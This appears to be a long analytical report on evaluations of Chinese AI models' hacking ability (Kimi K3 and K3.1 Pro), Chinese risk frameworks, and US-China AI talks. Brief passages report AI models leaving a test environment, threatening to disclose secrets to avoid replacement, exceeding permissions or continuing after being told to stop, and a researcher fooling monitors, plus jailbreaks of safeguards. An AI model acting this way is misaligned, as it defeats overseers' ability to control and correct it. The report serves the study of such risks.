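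| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 runs | – | 6 and 7 of 10 runs for the two best |

The decimal places come from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), a *South China Morning Post* report that presented the results as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. That is a reasonable interpretation of the ExploitBench scores, but the network attack results are less reassuring. K3 usually stalled about halfway, but in one of its ten runs it reached step 32 and took over the whole network without help. The other nine runs must have averaged about step 15.

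A one-in-ten success rate can be enough for an attacker with a large budget. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance, twenty attempts would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. The 10 percent estimate is very rough, because a model with that success rate would fail all ten runs about 35 percent of the time, and the institutes would then have reported no complete attack.

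UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. K3 completed a simulated attack, which was easier than a real one because the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the end. Four closed models that were already publicly available had completed the same attack before K3.

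K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers again switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the table shows the gap in ability. The gap in what an ordinary criminal could get from each model was probably smaller, since the public versions of the American models keep those safeguards.

The institutes reported exactly how well a Chinese model did at breaking into Chrome but did not name the leading American models, one of which did more than twice as well.

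### Relying on one benchmark

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without further explanation. Before Moonshot released the weights, the model could run only on computers that the company controlled or had approved. Under such an arrangement, every question testers send may end up on the developer's servers, which is a good reason not to send secret ones. Testers also can't adjust all the settings or be sure that the model behind the service is identical to the one the developer will publish.

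As a result, the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, while the estimates for the other models draw on more tasks in more areas of hacking. The institutes calculated K3's estimate with a version of the item response method that CAISI used for DeepSeek. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one piece of software, so a model that is bad at attacking browsers but good at exploiting stolen passwords would look weaker than it is. The institutes gave K3 a wider margin of error for this reason, but that margin can't account for skills the benchmark doesn't test.

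The small number of tasks also limits what the zero for code execution can show. If K3 could fully exploit 7 percent of such flaws, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of scoring zero on 41 of them. Scores also vary a little between assessments. GLM-5.2 got 24.4 percent here and 21.4 percent in CAISI's other published figures. K3 scored almost eight points higher than GLM-5.2, so it is probably better at hacking, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

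Unsuitable settings could also have lowered K3's score, as they did GLM-5.3's in Japan. The 32 percent score was plausible, so it would not have prompted the testers to look for such a mistake.

### Four days, including a weekend

The assessment came out on a Thursday and the weights were due by the following Monday, leaving one working day and a weekend in between.

Moonshot had the most options. It could have postponed the release, kept the weights private or trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, but it was not obliged to do any of these. It also had no obvious reason to wait, since the results showed K3 well behind models that the public could already use.

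A company defending its systems could install overdue browser updates, reset old passwords and check which of its machines were reachable from the internet, but it could not redesign a badly built network or replace equipment that no longer received updates. Most of the steps it could take were already good advice before K3, and UK AISI had repeated the National Cyber Security Centre's recommendation that organisations invest in basic security.

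Testers had too little time for a fuller evaluation. UK AISI was waiting for the weights before running its usual hacking tests on Kimi K3. Waiting makes technical sense because testers with the weights can run everything on their own computers, but it means the most informative tests come too late to affect the release.

Four days would have been more awkward if the institutes had found that K3 matched the best American models. If they had published that result, defenders would have known to hurry, but criminals would also have known that a very capable hacking model was about to become free to download. Officials might have preferred to approach Moonshot or the Chinese government privately, which is hard to arrange over a weekend without an existing contact.

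Moonshot released the weights as promised, under a restrictive licence, according to the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence can influence companies that worry about being sued, but it won't stop a ransomware gang. The model's size is a bigger obstacle. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs eighteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who wanted to misuse K3 would have to rent computers from a company that could cut them off, or pay someone else to run the model. This gives defenders some protection as long as large models remain expensive to run.

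### What testers learned from the weights

The security firm Irregular ran K3 on its own computers, so it did not have the hosting problem. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests of increasing difficulty:

- **Atomic Tasks** are limited technical problems. K3 did well, solving challenges that involved forged certificates, attacks on encryption, browser exploits and break-ins across several machines.
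- **CyScenarioBench** consists of attacks with many stages. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one. GLM-5.2 had often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but never a whole scenario.
- **FrontierCyber** asks for new research on real software. K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

These results support the joint assessment's ranking of K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the best closed models. They also cover some of what ExploitBench left out. Irregular found K3 particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting publicly known techniques, which fits its one full success in UK AISI's simulated network. K3 probably poses more risk to a company with an unpatched server than one would expect from its zero for code execution in Chrome.

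The gap can also close quickly. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could complete a CyScenarioBench attack. Closed models first did so in early 2026, and K3 followed within months. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to reliability, meaning how well a model keeps track of a long operation and recovers from failures. If so, developers could narrow the gap further just by making their models better at long tasks of any kind, which customers want.

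In August, a US security firm reported that K3 had left one of UK AISI's test environments, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

### Removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more computing power spent on its later training, in which the model practised tasks from hundreds of fields. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter account of the announcement, summarises what the company found about hacking. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources:

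1. security-related text in the general data that the model had studied before the practice stage
2. security exercises among the practice tasks

It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming material. Maier writes that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. This seems only partly right, because someone had put security exercises into the practice tasks, presumably as good training for a programming assistant.

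Moonshot then compared the public version with one that it had trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores. All four are exactly what a test with 21 tasks would produce:

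| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unpublished) | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The test could also have had 42 or 63 tasks, or another multiple of 21. If it had 21, the later training took the model from seven solved tasks to nineteen, and it solved two fewer after the data was removed. Chance alone can easily produce a two-task difference between training runs, so this is weak evidence that removing the data had any effect. A drop is still plausible, because training on less data about a subject usually makes a model worse at it.

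Whatever the exact number of tasks, the released model is still much better at hacking than K3. Its weights are public, and it can write working attacks for most of the recent flaws in Moonshot's own test. The data removal therefore looks more like a small reduction than the "curb" in AsiaOne's headline, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

In Moonshot's tests, K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 33.3 percent of tasks, while in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI in July it did so on none. Both results may be correct. Chrome's JavaScript engine may be a harder target, and Moonshot gave hints and allowed three attempts. Moonshot may also know better how to get the most out of its own model. The zero in July did not mean that K3 was unable to write a working attack.

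The jump also means that if distillation held K3 back, the effect was easy to overcome. Distillation is the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered it as an explanation for K3's low scores. It could produce a model that is weak at hacking if the stronger model refused questions about hacking, since its answers would then contain little on the subject. But K3.1 Pro is built on K3, and its score more than doubled within about three months even after Moonshot had removed the hacking data.

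### Moonshot's reasons

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. Maier reports that the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

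Moonshot's rule depends on what closed models can do, whereas a threshold in a typical safety framework applies regardless of other models' abilities. The rule permits a more dangerous open model whenever a closed developer has released something stronger. If the best closed models improve quickly, the level of hacking ability that Moonshot will publish also rises quickly.

The reasoning behind the rule is that attackers gain little from a model weaker than one they can already use. This is partly true, but the stronger models come with monitoring, refusals and account bans. A criminal whom Anthropic has banned gains a good deal from a slightly weaker model that nobody can take away. Moonshot's comparison would be more convincing if it accounted for these safeguards, for example by examining how much help an attacker can get from the closed models before their developers notice.

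The rule makes more sense when K3.1 Pro is compared with other open models. By Moonshot's count, the version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but the released version scored slightly below it. The cuts may therefore have stopped K3.1 Pro from becoming the strongest open model on this test, though the margins are one or two tasks if the test had 21 tasks.

The argument about defenders also conflicts slightly with the cuts to hacking data. Finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to attack, so a model trained on less hacking data is probably also worse at reviewing old software. Moonshot evidently thought the tradeoff was worth making for an open release.

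### What outsiders can check

Now that the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can measure K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, for example by running ExploitBench and comparing the score with K3's 32 percent. They can also test its refusals. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the refusals were easy to defeat. This makes the data removal more important, because a model that never learned a skill cannot be prompted to use it.

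Three of Moonshot's other claims are beyond outsiders' reach:

- **The effect of the cuts.** This depends on the version trained without them, which Moonshot kept. Even a perfect score on a public benchmark would not show whether the unfiltered model was better.
- **The test itself.** The tasks are unpublished, so nobody else can look for errors in them, confirm how many there were or run a rival's model under the same conditions. The score for V4.1-Flash is also Moonshot's, and DeepSeek might have got more out of its own model.
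- **The data removed.** Weights don't come with a list of what the model read. Moonshot could have removed nearly all its security material or only the most obvious parts, and the public model would look much the same from outside.

Like CAISI, Moonshot has a sensible reason to keep its tasks private, but it could still have invited an outside tester to run both versions and report the scores without publishing the tasks. A few days would probably be enough. The test would also have shown how the cuts affected ordinary programming ability, which other developers would want to know before making similar cuts. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents; Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent. K3.1 Pro can clearly still program well, but this comparison does not show how much ability it lost.

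### Safety practice without membership

Moonshot did a small version of what the Seoul signatories promised, but only for hacking. It measured a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, stated what it would not release, applied a safeguard, tested again and published the result in its announcement. The Chinese companies that did sign at Seoul had not published even a framework by the end of 2025. Moonshot's exercise was narrower than a framework. Its before-and-after comparison would not help a health ministry worried about pathogens, and its stated aim includes no procedure for the next model and does not provide for anyone outside the company to enforce it.

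The methods were already public. Bengio and colleagues had described research on removing dangerous material from training data, and UK AISI had published work on managing the risks of open models during training. A company can read this work without belonging to a network or signing a code. Methods spread easily this way across borders, even when governments barely talk to each other.

It is harder to say why Moonshot acted in October. China's commerce and science ministries had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the launch, but the published draft came too late to have caused the cuts, which Moonshot must have made before or during training. The company might have known about the proposal in advance. It was also under pressure from Washington. Constantin reports that the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. K3's time outside its test environment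 had also brought unwelcome attention in August. Or Moonshot's researchers may have been alarmed by what they measured.

Moonshot's motive affects what it is likely to do next. A developer that cut hacking data to avoid a ban will probably stop doing so if the ban never comes, while one that was worried by its own results may go further with a stronger model. Signatories can change course too, as Anthropic and others did when they weakened their pledges to pause, but readers can at least see what changed in a signatory's published policy. Moonshot has published only one aim and one comparison, and it can drop both without announcing it.

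## What evaluators in China can see of American models

Outsiders could check Moonshot's claims about Kimi K3.1 Pro because Moonshot had published the weights. The strongest American models are closed, so a laboratory in Beijing can study them only through a service the developer controls. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in mainland China.

### Access to closed models

Many people in China use these models anyway. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes start-ups, researchers and enthusiasts finding more and more sophisticated ways around Anthropic's blocks over the past year. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of its Mythos model with safeguards, in June 2026, many users posted their impressions on Chinese social media. The American government's order then made Anthropic withdraw the model for several weeks.

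This kind of access is a poor basis for safety testing. Anthropic can close an account in the middle of a study. A researcher who buys access through a reseller can't be sure which model is answering. Any researcher who finds a serious flaw has to report it to a company whose rules they have broken.

Anthropic has good reason to be wary. In September 2025 it uncovered a spying campaign that it confidently blamed on hackers backed by the Chinese state, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security. But the block probably deters honest testers more than spies, because spies will put more effort into getting around it.

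### The request for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 without offering it to the public. *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, published in The European Conservative, reports that about 40 American and British institutions had access that spring. Citing *The New York Times*, it also reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and that the company refused immediately. The request alarmed the US National Security Council.

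The refusal was sensible, since Anthropic could not have prevented the think tank from passing its access to the Chinese military or intelligence services. But it also limited what Chinese defenders can learn about the model. A power company in Shandong could be a target of an attack planned with Mythos, and it has to rely on published accounts to know what the model can do.

Chinese officials reacted with alarm, as the state security minister's warning in September showed. Experts writing for an international audience were more measured. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study that Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led for the World Internet Conference, had contributors from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, among others. It cites UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos as evidence that models can carry out multi-step attacks on undefended networks. It also cites OpenAI's system card for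 GPT-5.6 as evidence that models could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target.

Much of the other evidence that evaluators in China use about American models also comes from Western publications. They rely on METR for the length of tasks that agents can finish, and on OpenAI's own account for the break-in at Hugging Face. Their evidence that models threatened to disclose secrets to avoid being replaced comes from Anthropic's experiments in fictional companies. They can rely on such sources only as long as American companies and British testers keep publishing.

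### Shanghai AI Lab's framework

Chinese institutions also run their own tests. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. It defines "red lines", outcomes that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", early warnings. To judge how close a model is to a line, evaluators consider together where people will use it, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. For example, the same coding ability is more dangerous in an agent connected to a hospital's network than in a chat window.

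The result puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green** models are suitable for routine release, with continued monitoring.
- **Yellow** models need stronger safeguards and controlled release.
- **Red** models should not be developed or released further until someone has reduced the risk.

These zones resemble the thresholds in American companies' safety frameworks, but Shanghai AI Lab applies them mostly to other developers' models, whose release it cannot block.

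Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese and ten Western, including five closed American models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. No model reached the red zone.

| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research, where a model hides its own goals while developing AI | All below the yellow line |
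| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | Tested, but not assigned a zone |

The laboratory also found that newer models were gradually getting lower safety scores on hacking, persuasion and collusion.

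### The 2026 hacking tests

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas for a new set of models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested eight Chinese models and five American ones, four of them closed.

Ten of these models took PACEbench, a hacking benchmark with 32 test environments. In 17 of them, the model attacks one machine with a known flaw. Seven contain several machines, usually including some that are secure, so the model has to find the vulnerable ones. In five, it has to break into one machine and use that to reach the next. In the last three, a firewall protects the target. A model passes an environment if it succeeds in at least one of five attempts. The four groups count for 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent of the overall score, in that order.

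The published results contain a contradiction. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any firewall, but their scores credit Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 with one success each. A success there is worth a third of 20 percent, or about 0.067 points. The last column below shows the scores without it:

| Model | Country | Published score (maximum 1) | Score with no firewall successes |
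|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 0.335 | about 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 0.280 | about 0.21 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 0.190 | 0.19 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | 0.170 | 0.17 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 0.166 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 0.161 | 0.16 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 0.153 | about 0.09 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | China | 0.063 | 0.06 |
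| Grok 4 | United States | 0.012 | 0.01 |

The order stays the same, but GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen3-max shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.02. The text also calls Seed-OSS the weakest model, although Kimi K2 and Grok 4 scored lower.

Grok 4 solved only one of the 17 simplest tasks. It may be weak at hacking, it may have refused, or the testers' settings may have suited it badly, as happened when Japan's institute first tested GLM-5.3. Without the developer's help, testers cannot easily tell whether the model refused or a filter around it blocked the request. CAISI avoids part of this problem by testing American models with their outer safeguards switched off. Shanghai AI Lab had no comparable arrangement with the American developers, so its scores probably understate what their closed models can do, even though two of them came first and second.

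### Agreement with Western testers

Chinese and Western results on hacking broadly agree. CAISI also found the best American models ahead of Chinese ones in 2025. Liu and colleagues found that models could exploit single flaws but lost track of the goal when they had to move through a network, and no model finished the longest chain of attacks. UK AISI saw the same weakness in models of that period, but closed models had completed its 32-step attack by July 2026. The Shanghai tests ended on 31 January, so their reassuring results were out of date within months.

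AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a more alarming account of 2025, when models began to complete hacking tasks that usually require a human with more than ten years of experience. This is compatible with Shanghai AI Lab's finding that no model had crossed the yellow line, because AISI compared models with human skill on separate tasks, while the yellow line concerns a realistic threat.

On biology, UK AISI found that models outperformed experts with doctorates on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that models were in the yellow zone. Several American companies had reached a similar conclusion when they added safeguards that year.

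The two also agree that self-replication was still difficult. UK AISI tested five leading models in late 2025 and found that they were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines.

Some of this agreement comes from shared methods. Shanghai AI Lab uses UK AISI's Inspect software and the public hacking benchmark Cybench, which CAISI also uses. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but if a benchmark misses a danger, testers in both countries will miss it. Independent tests such as PACEbench are therefore useful despite the errors in their reporting. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another, from the research institute Beijing-AISI. Qiao and colleagues cite it for evidence that some models exceed their permissions or carry on after a user tells them to stop.

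### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Each Shanghai AI Lab report covers a different set of models at one point in time. Concordia AI tracks changes over time through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which runs the same kinds of tests on models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025.

Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that the trends had split, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can train a model to refuse a request about nerve agents and easily check whether it does. It is much harder to test whether a model would deceive its operators in a situation they did not anticipate.

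Western results partly support the first finding. Hijacking attacks that worked on DeepSeek's models in 2025 failed against GLM-5.2 a year later. But Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts, so better refusals do not always withstand a determined attacker.

Nationality again explains only part of the difference between developers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project tied to the European code, gives Anthropic 73.5 points and DeepSeek 31.6, but it gives xAI and Z.ai almost the same scores, 59.6 and 59.3.

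Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A sharp rise is plausible because the new models released in spring and summer were much more capable. Some of the rise could come from changes to the platform, and a severalfold rise in an index does not mean that harm is several times more likely.

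DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. These terms are better than those American companies set for many pre-release tests, which let the company edit the text. If OpenAI or Anthropic commissioned a similar assessment, Chinese readers would get evidence about an American model from a tester they know.

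### What insiders can publish

Chinese testers cannot examine models that American companies use internally or are preparing for release. They also cannot find out whether a model reached the American government's threshold, because the benchmark is classified and the August framework is unpublished.

The American public knows little more about American models than evaluators in China do. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has unusually good access to American companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and several reviews of companies' risk assessments, including Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research.

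METR also describes an exercise in which one of its researchers played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

Officials in China have the same access to METR's public reports as the American public. Neither group can see all the evidence behind the reports, and the company under test may have removed some of it before publication.

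### The two directions compared

| | Western testers studying Chinese open-weight models | Chinese testers studying American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Download the weights | Send requests to a service that bars users in China |
| Timing | After release, or a few days before the weights appear | After public release; not at all for a restricted model |
| Safeguards | Can try to remove them | Must work around them |
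| Repeating a test | Possible indefinitely on the same copy | Only while the developer keeps that version online |
| Hidden facts | Training data, internal tests, unreleased versions | The same, plus the weights |

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders can compare a developer's claims about an open model with what the model does, attack it with the same tools criminals would use and study its internal workings. They also acknowledge that the developer can no longer see who misuses it. Anthropic could detect the 2025 spying campaign because the requests went through its own service, whereas the developer of an open model would probably have seen nothing.

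The asymmetry comes from how companies release their best models, so it has exceptions in both directions. Shanghai AI Lab tested Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public, and could do the same with Amazon's Ergo. When a Chinese company keeps a model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-max, Western testers can use only the public service.

Chinese scholars also worry about what may be hidden in foreign model weights, as American politicians do about Chinese models. According to Concordia AI's summary of their paper, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University found that China had no adequate way to monitor foreign open-source models for backdoors, and proposed a permanent centre to assess them.

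CAICT, the state think tank, could do some of this work. In February 2026 it expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list, and it usually publishes results without naming the models. If CAICT found a serious flaw in an American open-weight model and didn't name the model, neither its developer nor its users would know it was the one with the flaw.

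## The US-China talks and proposals for verification

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the network of AI institutes, which China has not joined, provides the two countries with such a channel. The agreement followed four months of talks, and American officials have often described the results more favorably than Chinese officials have.

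### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed working together on AI guardrails. Asked which ones, he answered "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

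In July the two sides were planning a September meeting, with Bessent leading the American side, but had not settled the dates, participants or agenda (Quartz, 2026). Reuters later reported that Chinese officials defended their companies' training methods in talks that July. Those talks were probably preparatory, since China's commerce ministry counts a September session as the first AI dialogue. That session was part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). There the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

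Xi arrived in Washington a few days later for a state visit, and both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements together. They match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and says both leaders agreed to use the term, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

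The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel and dialogue with the United States one of several other channels, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", which is close to what Kratsios ruled out.

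Bessent raised expectations again on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. After the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said AI should stay under human control, but it does not mention the military.

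| Subject | American announcement | Chinese announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | A "protocol" (Bessent, May) | Only that there would be a dialogue |
| Sharing methods for testing before release | Expected (Bessent, November) | Not listed |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Agreed (Bessent, November) | Only that AI should stay under human control |

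Only the dialogue and the incident channel appear in both countries' announcements, though the military statement could still turn out to be real. In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander regard that as a good model because each side had its own reasons for the policy and did not need a treaty. But both governments announced that position publicly, which they have not both done for the military statement.

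The next session of the dialogue was due in November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a session. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Unofficial talks

Scientists began meeting before the current round of diplomacy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also held expert discussions of the official dialogue in October and November 2026.

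Participants in unofficial meetings can speak frankly because nothing they say is binding. For the same reason, they can't promise that a government will act on a warning, and few of them know what classified tests have found. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, sensibly suggests using these meetings for less sensitive subjects and leaving the rest to governments.

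### The distillation dispute

The two sides disagree most bitterly about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can cost far less than building the same abilities from scratch.

The White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in April, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). On 8 September, less than two weeks before the first AI dialogue, three US security agencies repeated the accusation in an advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique, and developers everywhere do train small models on the answers of larger ones. The practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products, and a company in China has to get around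 their geographic blocks to collect the answers.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot tell from a model's weights how much distillation contributed.

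The dispute makes safety testing harder. A distillation campaign and a Chinese safety test look much the same to Anthropic, because in both, an account that hides its location sends a long series of systematic questions. Blocking one will usually block the other. American companies could offer known Chinese testers accounts with a fixed limit on use. This would work well for short question sets but less well for tests of agents, which produce long records of a model's work that a competitor might want to copy.

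### Pacing and chips

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea. In November Amodei proposed American legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Beijing rejected the call for a slowdown.

Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious of a slowdown that begins while American models are ahead, because it could preserve the American lead. Amodei's company also bars users in China and turned down a Chinese think tank that wanted access to Mythos. American critics can object that a slowdown could help China instead. On Raschka's index, open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a 90-day wait that bound only American laboratories might use up most of their lead. Neither side can check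 whether the other is observing a pause.

Chinese laboratories complain that American limits on chips undermine their safety work. Testing a model uses the same scarce processors as training and serving it, so a company that is short of chips may cut its tests first. The argument is strongest for safety work that needs a lot of computing, such as retraining a large model to see what an attacker could turn it into, but it is weak for ordinary tests. At UK AISI's estimated prices, ten attempts at its simulated network attack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost about $12, and publishing the results takes no chips.

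### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, assumes that binding agreements between the two countries are probably out of reach. Sheehan instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the risks from its own models for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would also share information about emerging threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a new pathogen or evading human control.

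Talking about tests can also teach the other side how to build the ability being tested. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. Nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely, but the rule still separates easy cases from hard ones. A method for detecting that a model is deceiving its testers mostly helps safety, while a set of working attack exercises could be used directly to train a model.

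Second, Sheehan expects the talks to show each side how competent the other is. Officials who have never heard how Beijing tests models will assume that it doesn't, and will race on that assumption. Sheehan thinks sustained discussion usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if nobody trusts its promises. This is plausible when specialists attend. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts but the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade. The September session, held within trade negotiations, could easily go the same way.

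Sheehan also insists that the dialogue must not become a bargain in which China offers more safety in return for more chips, because a government that tests models only as a concession will test them badly. This is good advice, but the trade setting makes it harder to follow.

Self-interest does less to protect third countries. Beijing has strong reasons to stop a model that threatens Chinese banks, but weaker ones to worry about a Chinese open-weight model that criminals use against hospitals in Brazil. American officials similarly tend to overlook the damage that American models do abroad. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough as the technology develops.

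### Brookings' list of risks

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, endorse the parallel approach and propose three subjects for the first talks:

- models that help with cyberattacks
- models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use
- unreliable models, whose false statements or faulty code could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure

The most urgent subjects on this list are also the hardest to discuss. Axios points out that both governments are testing what frontier models can do in offensive hacking, possibly for use against each other, so each would be reluctant to explain its methods. Officials could share findings on faulty code in power-station software with little risk. Biological weapons fall in between, because neither government wants a terrorist to have a new pathogen, but a good test of whether a model helps to make one contains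 dangerous information.

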